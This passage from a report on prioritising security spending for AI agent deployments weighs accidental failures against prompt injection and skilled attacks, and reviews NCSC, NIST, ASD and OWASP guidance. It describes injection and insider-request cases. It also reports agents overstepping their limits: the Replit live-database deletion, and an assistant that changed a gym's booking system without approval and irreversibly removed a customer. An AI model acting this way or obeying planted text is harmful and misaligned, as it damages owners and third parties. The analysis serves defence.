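| Separate credentials and tested backups | \$20,000 | \$200,000 | \$105,000 |
| Expert testing and repairs | \$300,000 | \$400,000 | \$20,000 |

With two skilled attempts a year, sophisticated attacks cause more than three quarters of the company's loss. The company should still buy credentials and backups first, because each dollar spent on them removes \$10 of loss, compared with \$1.33 for expert testing. It should then buy the testing, since that would remove \$360,000 of the remaining loss. With only one skilled attempt every ten years, the testing would cost 15 times what it saves.

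A deployer therefore needs the frequency of skilled attacks mainly to decide on the second purchase. The first is worth making either way.

Public records can't supply the missing percentages, because most of the sources that Kumar and colleagues used don't show whether a safeguard worked. The potential loss is easier to estimate. David C advises developers to assume that a successful prompt injection could let an attacker do anything the agent's tools allow. A deployer can therefore estimate how much the worst use of each tool would cost. This gives an upper limit, and the average loss may be much lower.

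Not using an agent may be cheaper than any defence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

### Ordinary failures first?

Failures that involve no attacker account for a large share of the harm recorded in both general catalogues, and many are cheap to limit. For example, a separate test database costs little compared with losing a live one.

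Limits on access also work against attackers. A company that starts by preventing accidents therefore gets some protection from attacks it has never seen, without having to guess how often they occur.

These shared remedies, however, mostly remove access the agent didn't need. A mail assistant has to read mail and send replies, so an attacker can still misuse those two permissions after all the others are gone. As the easy limits take effect, a larger share of the remaining loss will come from disclosure and deliberate misuse, and a company that keeps concentrating on accidents will miss it. That is a good reason to turn to those risks once the easy limits are in place, but not to delay the limits.

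### Skilled attacks first?

Pustozerova and colleagues note that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap, reliable methods such as phishing and stolen credentials. Attackers have not yet used inputs optimised against a particular model on a large scale. The paper still recommends defending against such attacks early, because they could do great damage, which an agent's autonomy could make worse. The two studies it cites on attackers' preferences date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about attackers who can now target agents that spend money and run code.

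Unlike a badly configured database, attackers also adapt. If a company blocks requests from strangers, attackers can plant text in documents, and if it blocks that, they can look for flaws in the surrounding software. Once they find a method that works, they can use it against every company with the same product.

David C gives SQL injection as a warning. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. Default settings improved only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. A company that waits for a long record of incidents may act too late. But the precedent supports early work on attacks in general, rather than on sophisticated ones specifically, because many SQL injection attacks needed little skill by the time they peaked.

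That attackers adapt is also the best reason not to begin with defences against skilled attackers. Someone who can get a mailbox by asking for it doesn't need to chain software flaws, so a defence against elaborate attacks achieves little while simple requests still work. The records described earlier also include no confirmed financial loss from a skilled attack on somebody else's agent. The \$1 million in the example is a guess about what could happen.

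For most deployers, this favours starting with limits on damage that are easy to add, then protection against simple requests and planted text, then defences against skilled attacks. Blocking the easy methods may lead to more skilled attempts, so the deployer should re-estimate their number after each improvement. A company has reason to do all three at once if its data would attract a capable attacker from the start, or if it could never recover from a leak.

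### Four deployments

For **an internal coding agent** that only employees can reach, failures without an attacker are probably the greater risk. The agent changes working systems all day, so it often encounters hazards, and coding agents account for most of the accidents in real use in which an agent acts on the wrong target. If the agent can't touch live data, an accident may waste no more than an afternoon's work, and malicious packages become the larger concern. Attacks also matter more if the agent reads bug reports that anyone can file.

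An internal agent can still receive hostile requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the IT group authorized to give that order. A company should give more weight to plain-language attacks when many employees can instruct one powerful agent.

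A customer-service agent probably faces more plain-language attacks than sophisticated ones, because anyone can message it for free. But each successful attack may cause only a small loss. In an invented example, the agent receives 1,000 dishonest refund requests a year, 10% succeed, and the payment software limits each refund to \$50, so the loss is at most \$5,000 a year. A leak of customer records that costs \$500,000 would average \$10,000 a year, twice as much, even if it happened only once in 50 years.

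The order of priorities therefore depends on what else the agent can reach. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company connects a support agent to an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's privileges. The agent also relies on permission decisions made at start-up instead of checking each request. An attacker compromises the component, uses account functions that should need fresh approval, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The attacker doesn't need to persuade a model to do anything, so a company with this design should address the risk from untrusted components first. If the agent can only answer general questions, the most likely serious failure is a wrong answer to an honest customer.

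**A browser agent with saved logins** is the hardest of the four to rank. Random browsing would seldom expose it to hostile text. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 pages per million, so an agent that opened 20,000 random pages a year would encounter one roughly every six years. Only about 1% of those injections aimed to make an agent run a harmful command.

Attackers can seek out a browser agent by emailing its user or posting on a site where agents often look for answers, and one successful attack could give them access to the user's mail, bank and shopping accounts. Crude text rarely works on the best current models, so sophisticated attacks are probably the greater risk when such a model has access to valuable accounts. On a weak model, plain-language attacks are the greater risk because they need less effort and often succeed. If the saved logins open nothing valuable,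 accidents such as ordering the wrong item probably cause greater losses than either kind of attack. This ranking relies on researchers' demonstrations and the value of the accounts, since there are few known records of real losses from browser agents.

When several people can message one shared personal assistant, plain-language attacks are probably the greater risk, as they were in the laboratory where Ash gave away its mail. Honest users can cause the same kind of disclosure. The six agencies mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and a colleague could learn about a confidential meeting from it without meaning any harm. The remedy is the same as for an attack, which is to let the bot see only the meetings of the person asking.

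David C recommends a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that reads a stranger's email would then have only the access that the company would give the stranger. The drawback is that the assistant could no longer look up the owner's calendar while answering that email.

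If only the owner can reach the assistant and it reads little from outside, failures that involve no attacker are the greater risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to one that ABC News had reported. Without approval, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Part of the harm fell on that customer, so an owner who counts only their own losses will underestimate such failures.

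### Official and professional guidance

Guidance on agents mostly relies on expert judgement, and much of it does not rank the risks at all.

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre deals only with attackers, and it bases its argument on how language models work, without incident counts. Its most useful advice for setting priorities is to limit the agent's actions with ordinary software, which behaves predictably, and to distrust products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model. Such limits also reduce accidents, although the post doesn't discuss accidents.

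The centre has since paid more attention to agents that misbehave without an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes 2026 advice on the risks of excessive access and unpredictable behaviour. On 20 August the centre added interim advice after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre recommends sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access against both unintended and malicious activity. Real incidents clearly influenced this advice, but a few prominent cases can't show which class of risk harms deployers most. The centre plans to replace the interim advice with formal guidance.

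ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, covered the same events for its members and relayed the view that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. It recommends role-specific training for staff, which may help them notice that something has gone wrong. But if the advice is taken as a reason to rely on approval prompts, it conflicts with Anthropic's experiment, in which most of the paid testers approved an obviously dangerous command.

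The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats harm without an attacker as a security matter. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the new risks into three groups:

- attacks through hostile data, either while a model is in training or while it is in use
- models in which somebody has deliberately placed a backdoor
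- uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data.

The last group is broad enough to include the Replit deletion. But its examples are models that exploit loopholes in their goals or pursue the wrong goals, and an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy does neither.

NIST did not rank the groups. It asked developers, deployers and researchers for evidence, and one of its priority questions was how far anyone can undo an agent's unwanted actions. The request excluded ordinary software flaws, such as faulty login checks, to focus on risks from the models. That scope is reasonable, but a deployer can't separate the two kinds of risk in an attack like EchoLeak, which combined a model's mistake with conventional software flaws.

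NIST staff later summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The summary reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Agreement among people who chose to reply is useful expert opinion, but it can't show how often agents fail.

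The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, but don't rank them by frequency or loss. In a chapter on future risks, they say that threat intelligence on agents is still developing and that current tests may only partly reflect real conditions.

They take accidents seriously. Their group of behaviour risks includes agents that misread what a person wants, such as one that disables security updates to avoid restarts because its job is to keep a system running. But three of their five longer scenarios centre on a malicious person, including the one for behaviour risks, and only the one on accountability has no possible attacker.

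The agencies' advice on human approval comes closest to the loss calculation. They recommend grading each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choosing safeguards to match. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. A deployer could apply this today with rough estimates. The guidance is less helpful to a deployer with a small budget, because the agencies list dozens of other measures without ranking them by priority.

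It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent with production access or a browser agent with a bank login would not meet that condition. A company that uses one accepts more risk than these agencies recommend, whichever class it puts first.

OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a numbered list of risks for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that hundreds of experts contributed and that the categories respond to known incidents. Their announcement gives no frequencies or losses to support the order, so deployers should treat the list as expert judgement informed by examples.

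Sotiropoulos and colleagues list "Agent Goal Hijack" first, with EchoLeak as the example, and "Rogue Agents" tenth, with the Replit deletion as the example. They say that the risks are not theoretical. The Replit deletion destroyed a real company's records, but nobody has documented a victim of EchoLeak. A deployer who used the list's order to set spending priorities would protect a coding agent against hidden prompts long before giving it a separate test database.

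The tenth category's name could also mislead. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate it with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. A deployer who looks only for a rogue model may overlook the production credentials and shared database that made the Replit deletion possible.

The list is more useful for checking whether a plan has left something out. Kumar and colleagues matched each of the 451 registry records within its scope to at least one OWASP category. They don't treat the resulting counts as estimates of risk, because the categories overlap and fixed rules assigned some of the labels.
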